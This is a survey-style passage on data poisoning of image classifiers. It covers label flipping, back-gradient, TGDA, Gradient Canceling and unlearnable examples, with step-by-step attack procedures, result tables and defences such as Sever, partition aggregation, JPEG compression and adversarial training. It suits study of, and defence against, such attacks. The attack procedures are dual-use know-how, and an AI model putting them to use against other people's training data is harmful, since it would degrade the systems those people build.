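H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that shows how changing one weight affects the slope for each weight. For ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, this table would have about 121 trillion entries. Like the shortcut for SVMs, the formula is unreliable if training can end in a different minimum. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, say that attackers work on simplified versions of the problem because of the same indirect dependence.

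One simplification is to maximise the victim's own training loss, as Steinhardt and colleagues did with convex models. This works badly against neural networks, because the loss can rise on the poisoned points alone while the model stays just as accurate on clean data. When Lu and colleagues tried it on MNIST at ε = 3%, their convolutional network's accuracy rose slightly, from 99.13% to 99.55%.

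### Random and flipped labels

The simplest poison is a real image with the wrong label. Making it requires no optimisation and no knowledge of the model, but even a large amount does little harm if the wrong labels are random.

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, kept all their clean examples and added copies of the same images with random labels. On MNIST, a convolutional network still reached 91% accuracy with 100 randomly labelled copies for every clean image (ε = 10,000%, α = 99%). On CIFAR-10, a 101-layer ResNet reached 85% with ten randomly labelled copies per clean image. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, an 18-layer ResNet had the right answer among its top five guesses 70% of the time with five randomly labelled copies per clean image.

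Random labels do little harm because the wrong ones are spread across many classes. In the most extreme MNIST test, about 11 of every 101 labels for a digit were correct, including those that were right by chance, while each wrong label appeared about ten times. The correct label was therefore still the most common. Over many examples, the gradients from the random labels largely cancelled out, leaving a small gradient toward the correct label. The network needed a lot of clean data to learn from this weak signal. It took about 2,000 clean images to reach 90% accuracy with ten random labels per clean image, and about 10,000 with fifty. Rolnick and colleagues also tried four learning rates at each noise level and kept the best, which a victim unaware of the poison might not do.

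*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives a matching proof that, with K classes, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as the dataset grows, provided that the chance of a wrong label is below (K − 1)/K and the errors are spread evenly across the other classes. For ten classes the limit is 90%, where each of the nine wrong labels is as common as the right one and the labels carry no information.

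An attacker has no reason to spread the errors evenly. Rolnick and colleagues also biased the noise toward particular wrong classes, with 20 noisy labels for each clean one. Accuracy stayed high as long as the correct label was slightly more common than the most common wrong one. This suggests a crude attack that needs no optimisation, in which the attacker adds two copies of every clean image, both with the same wrong label. The wrong label then outnumbers the right one by two to one, and a network that follows the majority will be wrong nearly every time. This attack needs more poison than clean data, though, so the interesting experiments use a small ε.

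At small ε, even consistent label flipping barely affects neural networks. Lu and colleagues replaced each label y with 10 − y at ε = 3%. On MNIST, accuracy fell by 1.52 percentage points for logistic regression, but by only 0.05 for a three-layer network and 0.01 for a convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, it fell by 0.16 for ResNet-18. Lu and colleagues also report drops of 0.1 points or less for the two MNIST networks at ε = 100%. That is surprising if they used the same rule, because right and wrong labels would have been about equally common for most digits, the point at which the networks of Rolnick and colleagues stopped being robust.

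*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) found that random wrong labels did moderate damage to simpler models, but it tested no neural networks. The experiments mislabeled 5%, 10% or 20% of 8,000 MNIST images. At 20% (α = 20%, ε = 25%), accuracy fell from 90.05% to 83.00% for logistic regression and from 84.00% to 79.05% for a linear SVM. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, lost less than one percentage point.

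### Back-gradient optimisation

In 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues introduced the back-gradient attack, which optimises the pixels of the poison instead of only changing labels. It approximates the victim's full training with a short run of gradient steps. Because each step is ordinary arithmetic, the attacker can apply the chain rule backwards through the run to find how a small change to a poisoned pixel would change the final weights and therefore the validation loss. The attacker then adjusts the pixel and repeats the process. This avoids inverting the Hessian, but it captures only the effect of the first few steps.

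The attack did noticeable damage when the training set was a sample of 1,000 MNIST images. Lu and colleagues then ran it on the full dataset at ε = 3%. Logistic regression lost 2.53 points of accuracy, the three-layer network 0.37 and the convolutional network 0.09. Making the poison for the convolutional network took 2,153 hours, or about 90 days.

Part of the reason is the larger training set, which weakens this attack even when ε stays the same. A network trained on 1,000 images has seen few examples of each digit, so a few strange ones may shift its decision boundaries more easily. The attack also builds its points one at a time and has no efficient way to make many of them work together. Lu and colleagues trained on 42,000 images, for which the attack needed 1,260 points. The results on small samples had not been dramatic for deep networks either. Zhao and Lao (2020), in *Towards Class-Oriented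 Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, note that the inventors of the back-gradient attack called such networks challenging and the effect on them insignificant.

### Total Gradient Descent Ascent

Lu and colleagues designed their own attack, Total Gradient Descent Ascent (TGDA), to solve both problems. It estimates how the weights would respond to the poison once training has settled, and it makes all the poisoned points together. The attacker proceeds as follows:

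1. The attacker trains a copy of the victim's network on clean data. The attacker also trains a second network, the generator, to reproduce the images it receives.
2. The generator takes some genuine images with their labels and outputs altered versions. These are the poison, and they keep their original labels.
3. The attacker works out which change to the generator would most increase the validation loss after the victim has adapted, and takes one step in that direction.
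4. The copy of the victim takes 20 ordinary training steps on the clean data plus the current poison.
5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 for 200 epochs and then fixes the poison.

To measure the damage, Lu and colleagues trained a new network from scratch on the clean data and the finished poison.

Step 3 uses the total derivative, which gives the attack its name. Write f for the victim's training loss and ℓ for the validation loss. For a poisoned input x, the total derivative is

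−(∂²f/∂x∂w) · H⁻¹ · (∂ℓ/∂w)

The rightmost factor, ∂ℓ/∂w, gives the changes in the weights that would raise the validation loss. H⁻¹ adjusts for how quickly the training loss rises with each change, and the leftmost factor translates the result into changes to the poisoned input. The attacker uses conjugate gradient, a standard method, to find H⁻¹ · (∂ℓ/∂w) from a series of products of H with single vectors. This avoids writing out the full Hessian, H, which would take much more computation.

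A model with one weight shows what the formula measures. Suppose the clean data pull the weight w toward 1, with loss ½(w − 1)², and the poison pulls it toward a value x that the attacker chooses, with loss ½ε(w − x)². Training on both gives w* = (1 + εx)/(1 + ε), so moving x by 1 moves the trained weight by ε/(1 + ε), which is the contamination level α. At ε = 3%, α is 0.029, so the attacker must move x by about 34 to move the weight by 1. In a real network the effect differs from weight to weight, and the attacker looks for the directions in which a small amount of poison changes the weights most.

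The table shows how many percentage points each attack lowered accuracy by at ε = 3% in Lu and colleagues' tests. MetaPoison, a baseline, is a 2020 attack that Huang and colleagues designed for a different purpose, targeted poisoning. It simulates the next two training steps on 24 models at once and averages the results.

| Model and dataset | Clean accuracy | Label flipping | Back-gradient | MetaPoison | TGDA |
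|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.53 | – | 2.79 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 98.04% | 0.05 | 0.37 | – | 1.50 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13% | 0.01 | 0.09 | – | 1.11 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 69.44% | 0.45 | – | 1.13 | 4.29 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 0.16 | – | 2.05 | 5.54 |

TGDA lowered accuracy the most on every model, yet the poisoned ResNet-18 was still 89.41% accurate and the MNIST networks stayed above 96%. An owner might notice the drop on a test set, but the models would still work.

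These figures also depend on the attacker knowing which kind of model the victim will train. Poison made for logistic regression lowered the accuracy of the MNIST convolutional network by only 0.27 points. Poison made for the convolutional network lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 3.22 points, more than poison made for logistic regression itself did. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's model therefore seems to do better by making poison for a complex model than for a simple one, at least on MNIST.

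### Gradient Canceling

A year later, Lu and colleagues asked whether much worse models existed with weights close to those of a trained network. They changed the weights of trained MNIST networks directly, using gradient-based parameter corruption, which searches for the most harmful change of a given size. TGDA had moved the convolutional network's weights by 74% of their original size and lowered its accuracy by 1.11 points. A direct change of at most 50% lowered it by about 25 points. Much worse models therefore existed at a similar distance, and the remaining question was whether poisoned data could lead training to them.

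Their attack, Gradient Canceling, starts from a harmful set of weights and looks for data that would make training stop there. It rests on the condition that the gradients of the clean and poisoned data must cancel at the target's weights. The attacker:

1. computes the average gradient of the clean data at the target's weights, g(μ), which stays the same throughout;
2. takes a random sample of clean images as the first version of the poison;
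3. computes the poison's average gradient, g(ν), at the same weights;
4. adjusts the pixels to reduce ½‖g(μ) + ε · g(ν)‖², the remaining gradient of the mixture;
5. moves any forbidden pixel values back into the permitted range, if there is one, and returns to step 3.

Lu and colleagues ran this for 1,000 epochs and left the labels unchanged. Because the target is fixed, the attacker doesn't have to simulate the victim's training or estimate how the weights would respond, which is the hardest part of the two-level problem. But training isn't guaranteed to find the target, so they trained each network again from scratch on the mixture and measured its accuracy. The table gives the drops in percentage points.

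| Model and dataset | Clean accuracy | Drop in the target itself | ε = 3% | ε = 10% | ε = 100% | Accuracy left at ε = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35% | 70.87 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 | 25.34% |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 98.04% | 20.03 | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 | 85.99% |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13% | 24.78 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 | 75.33% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 21.69 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 | 76.62% |
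| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.65% | 24.77 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 | 46.50% |

(TinyImageNet has 200 classes, so chance level there is 0.5%.)

At ε = 3%, Gradient Canceling did about 2.5 times as much damage as TGDA to ResNet-18 and almost nine times as much to the MNIST convolutional network. It beat gradient matching, an attack adapted from targeted poisoning, on every model at every ε. Letting the attacker replace clean images instead of adding to them made almost no difference. The convolutional network lost 9.62 points instead of 9.55.

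As the third column shows, the attacks on neural networks aimed for models only about 20 to 25 points less accurate than the clean ones. If the attack had worked perfectly, ResNet-18 would still have been about 73% accurate. These experiments could therefore have shown a collapse to chance level only by accident, so the lack of one does not mean that it is impossible.

### Harsher targets

Lu and colleagues had more damaging target weights available. When they allowed a direct change as large as the weights themselves, the accuracy of the MNIST convolutional network fell to 12.98%, close to chance, and that of the three-layer network fell to 31.14%. A random change of the same size lowered the convolutional network's accuracy nearly as much, to 19.26%. Useless weights are therefore easy to find if an attacker can set them directly, but making training stop at them is hard.

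These models do not appear as targets in the main results because of how the researchers selected targets. They prepared several targets of increasing harshness, discarded those that needed more poison than they had according to the threshold τ, and ran Gradient Canceling on the rest. They kept a target only if the attack removed most of the remaining gradient when ε was close to τ. Of these, they chose the one with the lowest validation accuracy.

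A separate test on MNIST held ε at 100% and used targets of varying harshness. For targets with a τ above 100%, the gradient never came close to zero, so the attack did not produce the intended weights. The paper reports only the size of the gradient for these runs, so the accuracy of a network trained on the resulting poison is unknown.

They also tried halving all the weights of their original targets, which lowers τ without making the target less harmful. The damage grew in every case. At ε = 3%, the convolutional network lost 12.03 points instead of 9.55, and the three-layer network lost 9.29 instead of 6.10. At ε = 100%, the convolutional network's drop hardly changed, at 24.56 points, because it was already close to the target's drop.

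The effect on logistic regression was much larger. Its accuracy drop at ε = 3% nearly doubled to 44.11 points. At ε = 100%, its accuracy on ten digits fell by 79.55 points to 12.8%, so by the chance-level standard, adding poison once had made the model practically useless. But logistic regression is a convex model, the attack at ε = 100% used as much poison as clean data, and the poisoned images could have pixel values that no real image has.

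### Valid images and defences

The last condition also applies to the MNIST networks in the table. Gradient Canceling can increase the influence of a few poisoned images by giving them extreme pixel values, which a system that accepts only ordinary image files would never receive. Lu and colleagues repeated the MNIST tests with the poison clipped, moving any pixel value outside the clean data's range to the nearest value within it. At ε = 3%, clipping reduced the convolutional network's accuracy drop from 9.55 to 5.87 points and the three-layer network's from 6.10 to 3.25. At ε = 100%, the convolutional network lost 13.32 points instead of 23.80. Lu and colleagues don't give clipped results for CIFAR-10 or TinyImageNet, so the 13.73-point drop for ResNet-18 may overstate the damage valid images can do.

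They then tested two defences that have mathematical guarantees under certain conditions. The first, Sever, looks for training points with unusual gradients. It computes the gradient of every point on the trained model, finds the direction in which these gradients vary most, and gives high scores to points whose gradients lie far out in that direction. The defender removes the highest-scoring points and retrains the model. This method suits poisoning attacks because a small group of poisoned points can outweigh the clean data only if their gradients are large or all point the same way.

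| MNIST convolutional network | No defence | With Sever |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 3%, any pixel values | 9.55 | 5.55 |
| ε = 3%, clipped | 5.87 | 4.36 |
| ε = 100%, any pixel values | 23.80 | 21.05 |
| ε = 100%, clipped | 13.32 | 12.51 |

Sever removed up to two-fifths of the damage when the poison was scarce and extreme, but very little when it made up half of the mixture, because poison that common is no longer unusual. Clipped poison was also harder to detect, so an attacker who has to submit valid images does less damage at first, but Sever removes less of it. With both clipping and Sever, the network at ε = 3% was still about 95% accurate. The attacker in these tests did not try to evade Sever, and one who knew about it might do more damage.

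In Deep Partition Aggregation, the defender splits the training set into many separate parts, trains a small model on each and takes a vote among their predictions. A poisoned point ends up in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 700 models classify an image as a 7 and 300 classify it as a 1. Each vote the attacker turns from 7 to 1 narrows the lead of 400 by two, so the attacker needs at least 200 poisoned points to change the answer, whatever those points contain.

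Lu and colleagues tested this defence with 1,200 and 3,000 parts at ε = 0.8%. With 1,200 parts, the poison lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 1.66 points instead of 2.77. But each model had only a few dozen images to learn from, and the defence lowered accuracy on clean data from 99.13% to 95.53% with 1,200 parts and to 93.15% with 3,000. In this test the defence lowered accuracy more than the attack did, so it would only make sense for a defender who needed the guarantee or expected much stronger poison.

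### Networks that start from earlier training

Many developers take a network that somebody else has trained on a large collection of images, keep its layers fixed as a feature extractor, and train only a new linear layer on their own data. This makes training a convex problem again, where poisoning is easier.

In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) adapted Gradient Canceling to this setting, assuming that the feature extractor was trustworthy and that the attacker knew its weights. At ε = 3%, the attack lowered accuracy by 29.54 points when the new layer learned from the same images as the extractor, and by 39.35 points when it learned from a different dataset. These are the largest drops at that ε for any model in this section that contains a neural network. A drop of 39.35 points would bring a ten-class model to chance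 (10%) only if its clean accuracy had been about 49%.

Both figures come from unrestricted poison images, which look like coloured noise and have much larger pixel values than normal. When Lu and colleagues added a penalty to keep each poisoned image close to a genuine one, the drops shrank to 2.50 and 4.40 points. They suspected that the combined problem was too hard for the optimiser and divided it into three stages. The attacker first picks harmful weights for the linear layer, then finds features that would lead training to those weights, and finally looks for natural-looking images that produce those features. This did more damage than the penalised attack. The last stage limits the attack because there may be no ordinary image with the features the attacker wants. Lu concludes in the abstract of a 2025 doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in the Wild*, that a drastic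 difference between the extractor's original data and the new task can make models significantly more vulnerable.

Developers may also continue training all the layers of an existing network. The attacker can then know the starting weights, which removes a main uncertainty about how training will go. To poison such networks, Zhao and Lao altered an image so that the network became more confident of its true class and less likely to choose another, then labelled it as that other class. Training on an unmistakable frog labelled "deer" forces the network to greatly widen the range of images it classifies as deer.

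Their most striking result was on ImageNet, where the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 74.87% to 6.73%. The network assigned most images to the class that the attacker had chosen. Its accuracy was still above the 0.1% expected by chance with 1,000 classes, but hardly anyone could use such an inaccurate model. However, the further training used only one poisoned image, with no clean data to counteract it (α = 100%), so the result is little evidence of how poison works when mixed with clean data.

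Zhao and Lao also took a CIFAR-10 network with a test error of about 20% and continued training it on 1,000 images, a mixture of clean and poisoned ones. The error rose to just over 50%. That is a larger increase than TGDA or Gradient Canceling caused in any CIFAR-10 network trained from scratch, but at least 10% of the images were poisoned. The set was also only a fiftieth of the usual training set's size, and the attack worked better on smaller sets. The result suggests a risk for developers who update a network with small batches of new data, but it doesn't show what would happen in training on the full dataset.

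### Weak attacks or resistant networks?

The drops at small ε may have been so modest because attackers have not yet found the most harmful poison, or because neural networks have some built-in resistance that no one-time poison can overcome.

Results since 2017 support the first explanation, at least in part. At ε = 3%, the best result against the same MNIST convolutional network has risen from 0.09 points with the back-gradient attack to 1.11 with TGDA, 9.55 with Gradient Canceling and 12.03 with a halved target. More computation also helps. When Lu and colleagues gave the attacker 20 steps for each step by the victim, instead of one for every 20, TGDA's damage to the three-layer network rose from 1.50 to 1.71 points, but the attack took ten times as much computation.

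The choice of target has also limited the damage in these experiments. Lu and colleagues ran Gradient Canceling with the weights of a TGDA-poisoned network as the target. That network's accuracy was only 4.76 points below a clean network's, and at ε = 100% the attack lowered accuracy by 4.68 points. With their usual target, the same algorithm and amount of poison lowered it by 23.80 points. The target also explains why adding more poison seems to help so little in the table of results. ResNet-18 lost 13.73 points at ε = 3% and only 4.6 more with 33 times as much poison, but by then it was within about 3.4 points of its target. Because the target caps the damage, these results don't show a limit on poisoning itself.

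There is also evidence that neural networks resist poisoning better than linear models. They have lost less accuracy than logistic regression under label flipping, the back-gradient attack and TGDA, and in 2025 Lu still described them as significantly more robust than linear models. A plausible reason is that a large network can memorise the poisoned examples and still classify ordinary ones correctly, while a linear model has to compromise between the two. If this is right, the attacker must find points that the network can fit only by misclassifying clean images, and mislabelling a few per cent of the images does not achieve that.

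An availability attack also has a harder goal than a targeted one. When Xu and colleagues poisoned 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set in a targeted attack, the network assigned a chosen photograph of a plane to a chosen wrong class 79% of the time on average. An attack on the whole model, by contrast, has to outweigh thousands of clean images in every class.

Neither explanation accounts for everything. Clipping reduced the damage by roughly 40% on the MNIST convolutional network at ε = 3%, and that reduction comes from the limits on valid images, which would also constrain a better optimiser. But no experiment here has shown how much damage the best valid poison could do. A more direct test would aim for a target at chance level, restrict the poison to valid images, keep ε small and report the retrained network's accuracy even if the attack missed its target. An attack can do much of the intended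 damage without reaching its target. Poison at ε = 3% did nearly two-thirds of the ResNet-18 target's damage, although producing the target's weights provably requires an ε of at least about a third.

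## Experiments that alter the whole training set

Nearly all the networks in the previous section learned from clean data as well as poison, which limited the damage. An attacker who alters every training image (α = 100%) leaves no clean data to learn from. Researchers have repeatedly reduced networks' accuracy to chance level or below in this way, using changes that people can hardly see.

The "attacker" in these experiments is usually the data's owner, who publishes unlearnable examples in place of the original images. For example, a social media company might alter its users' photographs so that people can still view them but scrapers can't use them to train a good face-recognition system. The "victim" is whoever collects the images and trains a network on them. The owner normally doesn't know which network the victim will train, and can't change the images once they are public.

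The owner limits the change to each image, called the perturbation, so that the images stay usable. The usual limit is 8/255, which means no colour value on the 0 to 255 scale may change by more than 8. The labels stay correct. In the formulas below, δᵢ is the perturbation added to image xᵢ.

### Error-minimizing noise

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, tried to make each image so easy to classify that a network would learn almost nothing from it. Their perturbations solve

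min over δ, min over θ: Σ L(θ; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ), with every value in δᵢ between −8/255 and 8/255

Poisoners usually want a high loss, but here the owner and the network both push the training loss down. The owner makes the perturbations as follows:

1. The owner trains a stand-in network for a few steps on the images with their current perturbations.
2. The owner adjusts each perturbation to lower the stand-in's loss further, staying within the limit.
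3. The owner repeats both steps until the stand-in classifies nearly all the altered images correctly.

This works because a network learns little from examples it already classifies correctly with high confidence. The usual loss for classifiers is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. The slope of this loss with respect to the correct label's score is p − 1. At p = 0.5 the slope is −0.5, and at p = 0.999 it is −0.001, which is 500 times smaller. If the perturbation alone makes the network confident, the gradient is too small for it to learn much from the rest of the picture.

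A ResNet-18 trained on these images scored 19.93% on normal CIFAR-10 test images, compared with about 95% after clean training. A simpler version, which adds the same perturbation to every image in a class, reduced accuracy to 16.42%. Both accuracies are too low for the network to be usable, though they are somewhat above the 10% expected by chance. However, *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks* (Liu, Backes and Zhang, 2023) points out that a data collector can remove the shared perturbation in the simpler version by averaging the images in each class.

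### Adversarial poisons

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, got below chance by raising the loss instead. They used adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make an already trained network misclassify them. Other researchers had mostly used these to fool finished models, but Fowl and colleagues used them as training data:

1. The owner trains a network on the clean images and then fixes its weights, θ*.
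2. For each image, the owner looks for the perturbation that raises this network's loss the most, by taking 250 small gradient steps and moving any value that exceeds the limit back within it.
3. The owner publishes the altered images with their original labels.

Step 2 solves

max over δ: Σ L(θ*; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

In a class-targeted version, the owner pushes every image toward one particular wrong class, such as dogs toward cats:

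min over δ: Σ L(θ*; xᵢ + δᵢ, g(yᵢ))

Here g pairs each class with a different one. Because θ* never changes, the owner doesn't have to predict how the poison will affect the victim's training, which is the hard part of one-time injection. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10 for five types of network, all trained on poison that Fowl and colleagues made with a ResNet-18.

| Victim's network | Clean data | Limit 4/255 | Limit 8/255 | Class-targeted, 8/255 |
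|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 92.24% | 52.97% | 10.98% | 7.03% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.56% | 40.14% | 6.25% | 7.25% |
| GoogLeNet | 94.68% | 41.06% | 7.03% | 7.08% |
| DenseNet-121 | 94.90% | 42.91% | 7.16% | 6.22% |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.31% | 33.99% | 6.11% | 7.15% |

At 8/255, all five networks were useless by the chance-level standard, which matters for the later dispute over which attack did this first. On ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, the class-targeted version lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 66.56% to 1.45%, but the untargeted version lowered it only to 36.63%. Fowl and colleagues suspect that the network ignores untargeted perturbations because they push images toward too few classes to be useful to it.

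An accuracy below chance means that the network has learned something systematically wrong. To a network, a dog image pushed toward "cat" contains cat features, even though people still see a dog. Training on many such images labelled "dog" teaches the network that cat features mean dog, so it classifies real cats as dogs. In the class-targeted tests, the victim networks confused the same pairs of classes that the owner had chosen. Accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69% when Fowl and colleagues relabelled the altered images with the classes that the first network had assigned to them. A collector couldn't relabel the images this way without the owner's network or the clean data to train a similar one. Random noise of the same size lowered accuracy only slightly, to 90.52%.

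The damage could also be hard to notice. The poisoned ResNet-18 scored 99.99% on its altered training images and 6.16% on their clean originals. A collector who set aside some of the altered images for testing would probably see a high score too, and would discover the problem only by testing on clean images.

### Perturbations as shortcuts

Error-minimizing noise and adversarial poisons have opposite objectives but similar effects. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for a property the two share. They trained linear classifiers on the perturbations alone, giving each perturbation the label of its image. Linear classifiers fitted 100% of the error-minimizing perturbations and 91.5% of the untargeted adversarial ones, but only 49.9% of the clean CIFAR-10 images, so the perturbations were much easier to separate by class than the images.

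This suggests that the perturbations act as shortcuts. Networks are known to rely on features that happen to correlate with a label, such as grass in photographs of cows. If a faint pattern identifies the class in every training image, the network can learn the pattern instead of what the objects look like. Normal test images don't contain the pattern, so the network has learned little that helps classify them.

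To test whether a shortcut is enough by itself, Yu and colleagues made perturbations without using the images or any trained network. They generated random points around the corners of a high-dimensional cube, with one corner for each class. They turned each number in a point into an 8-by-8 block of pixels, scaled the result down and added it to an image of the corresponding class. They limited the root-mean-square change across an image to 6/255, rather than applying the usual cap to each pixel.

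This synthetic noise reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 13.54% on CIFAR-10 and to 8.0% on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs with ten classes. It took under three seconds to make on an ordinary processor, whereas error-minimizing noise for CIFAR-10 took about an hour on a graphics card. Without the blocks, the random cropping and flipping that developers routinely apply during training kept accuracy high. The attack worked less well on VGG-11, an older network, which still reached 28.3% on CIFAR-10.

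The experiment is good evidence that an easy shortcut can ruin a network, but shortcuts probably don't fully explain every attack. A network that had learned only a pattern absent from the test data should score around chance, while adversarial poisons push accuracy below chance because the network learns wrong associations from them. Later attacks also work with perturbations that are harder to separate by class.

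### Other ways to learn from the same images

The results above come from supervised learning, in which the network learns from labels throughout. A collector could instead use contrastive learning, which makes two randomly changed versions of each image, for example by cropping it, shifting its colours or turning it grey. It trains the network to give both versions similar internal features and to give different images different features. It uses labels only at the end, to train a linear classifier on those features.

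Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024), in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, found that contrastive learning defeats most of the older attacks. With SimCLR, a common contrastive method, a network reached 89.0% accuracy on images with error-minimizing noise and 90.6% on images with synthetic noise, against 91.3% on clean ones. One reason may be that the network can't link a pattern to a label before it has seen any labels. But Liu and colleagues got 89.04% with a contrastive method that uses labels, so the stronger random changes that contrastive methods make to the images probably matter as well.

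Wang and colleagues therefore included these stronger changes when they made the perturbations. They did this for both error-minimizing noise, in an attack called AUE ("augmented unlearnable examples"), and adversarial poisons, in an attack called AAP. AUE lowered accuracy to 18.9% under supervised learning and 52.4% under SimCLR, and class-targeted AAP lowered it to 9.2% and 39.1%. Liu and colleagues alternated between supervised and contrastive learning while making their perturbations, and kept accuracy at or below 41.72% across six learning methods.

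A collector can try several methods and keep the best network, so an attack should be judged by the highest accuracy that any method reaches. On CIFAR-10, none of these attacks brought that accuracy near chance. They came closer on some larger problems. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet poisoned with AUE, the best of five methods reached 7.5% accuracy, where chance is 1%. The figures also depend on the implementation. For adversarial poisons under SimCLR, Wang and colleagues report 48.4% accuracy and Liu and colleagues report 75.33%.

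Collectors can also start from a network someone else has trained. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) observes that most methods for making unlearnable examples assume training from scratch. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) identifies pretraining as a weakness of unlearnable examples and presents BAIT, an attack for networks pretrained on ImageNet. BAIT resisted JPEG compression except at the most extreme setting, which visibly damages the images.

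### Countermeasures

Adversarial training was the first defence to work well against a wide range of these attacks. At each step, the developer finds the small change to each training image that raises the loss most, and trains the network on the changed image:

min over θ: Σ max over δ′ of L(θ; xᵢ + δᵢ + δ′, yᵢ)

If the developer uses adversarial training and allows changes of up to 8/255, those changes include δ′ = −δᵢ, which restores the clean original. A network that classifies every nearby image correctly must therefore classify the original correctly too. In Fowl and colleagues' tests, adversarial training raised accuracy from about 7% to 83.01%. Its main drawbacks are extra computation and lower accuracy even when the training data is clean. Training a ResNet-50 this way on clean ImageNet images lowers its accuracy from 76.13% to 47.91%.

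Owners can design perturbations with this defence in mind. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) explains that error-minimising noise fails because adversarial changes can still raise the loss on the altered images, which gives the network something to learn. The paper instead chooses noise that minimises the loss after the worst such change.

Other countermeasures try to erase the perturbation. Compression removes fine detail, augmentation changes the images randomly during training, and purification uses a generative network to rebuild a cleaner version of each image. The table gives the supervised accuracy that Wang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. The same training on clean data gave 95.5%.

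| Defence | AUE | Class-targeted adversarial poisons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9% | 9.5% |
| Conversion to grey | 18.2% | 11.4% |
| UEraser-Max, a specially designed augmentation | 72.8% | 80.2% |
| JPEG compression | 84.9% | 84.6% |
| AVATAR, purification with a diffusion model | 85.0% | 87.7% |
| Adversarial training | 83.8% | 81.0% |

JPEG compression, which is built into ordinary image software, worked about as well as adversarial training. Standard augmentations were much weaker. Fowl and colleagues tried cutting out parts of images, mixing pairs of images and adding random noise, and accuracy never exceeded 16%.

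More recent attacks resist several of these defences. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) presents an attack called FUSE. Networks trained on FUSE images reached only 25.41% accuracy after JPEG compression at quality 50, and 54.56% at quality 10. When a purifier called D-VAE was applied to the training images, accuracy reached 91.42% for images with error-minimizing noise, close to the 93.29% for clean images, but only 12.23% for FUSE images. Purifiers are also hard to use on very large collections because they need complex models and extra data, according to *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*.

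FUSE may not keep this lead, because owners have to choose a perturbation when they publish their images, and collectors can store those images until a better defence is available. Work on such defences continues, for example in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (2026).

### What a few clean images do

A collector may not need any of these techniques. Adding a small number of clean images from elsewhere is usually enough.

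Wang and colleagues measured how the AUE attack weakens when it covers less of CIFAR-10. Supervised accuracy was 18.9% with every image altered, 75.6% with 95% altered, 82.2% with 90% and 87.6% with 80%. Leaving 2,500 of the 50,000 images clean therefore restored most of the lost accuracy. Class-targeted AAP weakened even faster, with accuracy rising from 9.2% at full coverage to 82.1% at 95%.

These figures don't show whether the altered images did any harm, because a network trained on fewer clean images would be less accurate anyway. The right comparison is with a network trained on the untouched images alone. Yu and colleagues made this comparison for three other attacks, and the table adds AUE results at the same coverage.

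| Share altered (α) | Untouched images | Untouched images alone | With error-minimizing noise | With adversarial poisons | With synthetic noise | With AUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5,000 | 82.6% | 85.2% | 85.3% | 85.7% | 82.2% |
| 80% | 10,000 | 86.5% | 86.8% | 88.2% | 86.3% | 87.6% |
| 50% | 25,000 | 92.4% | 92.8% | 92.2% | 92.9% | – |
| 20% | 40,000 | 93.9% | 94.1% | 93.7% | 94.0% | – |

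Altering part of the training set had almost the same effect as deleting that part. In Yu and colleagues' tests, adding the altered images to the clean ones changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.1 points. Accuracy with AUE was also within about a point of the clean-only figures, but this comparison is approximate because the two sets of figures come from different groups' experiments.

This is a failure for someone who wants to ruin the model, but it still counts as success for an owner, since the collector gains almost nothing from the altered images. Fowl and colleagues judge their attack by the owner's standard when only part of the training set is altered.

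Once the network has learned the shortcut, the altered images have almost no loss and their gradients are close to zero. These images therefore shorten each training step but hardly change its direction. The clean images don't contain the shortcut, so the network has to learn what is in the pictures to classify them. To do much harm, the altered images would need gradients that oppose those of the clean images.

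### Attacks designed for partial coverage

Yu and Sakuma (2025), in *Beyond Full Poisoning*, tried to overcome this with the Parameter Matching Attack. Like Gradient Canceling, it aims for the weights of a chosen bad model. The owner:

1. trains a "destination" network on some clean images plus the owner's images with random wrong labels;
2. trains a second network on the same clean images plus the owner's images with correct labels and perturbations;
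3. adjusts the perturbations after each training step to bring the second network's weights closer to the destination's.

The owner can use other images from the same source instead of the collector's clean images. Yu and Sakuma describe the attack as the first to lower performance by more than 30% when only part of the data is altered. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where training on clean data gave 94.2% accuracy.

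| Largest pixel change | 20% altered | 40% altered | 60% altered | 80% altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 93.5% | 92.3% | 91.3% | 90.9% |
| 16/255 | 92.7% | 91.1% | 83.9% | 78.0% |
| 25/255 | 88.4% | 72.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% |

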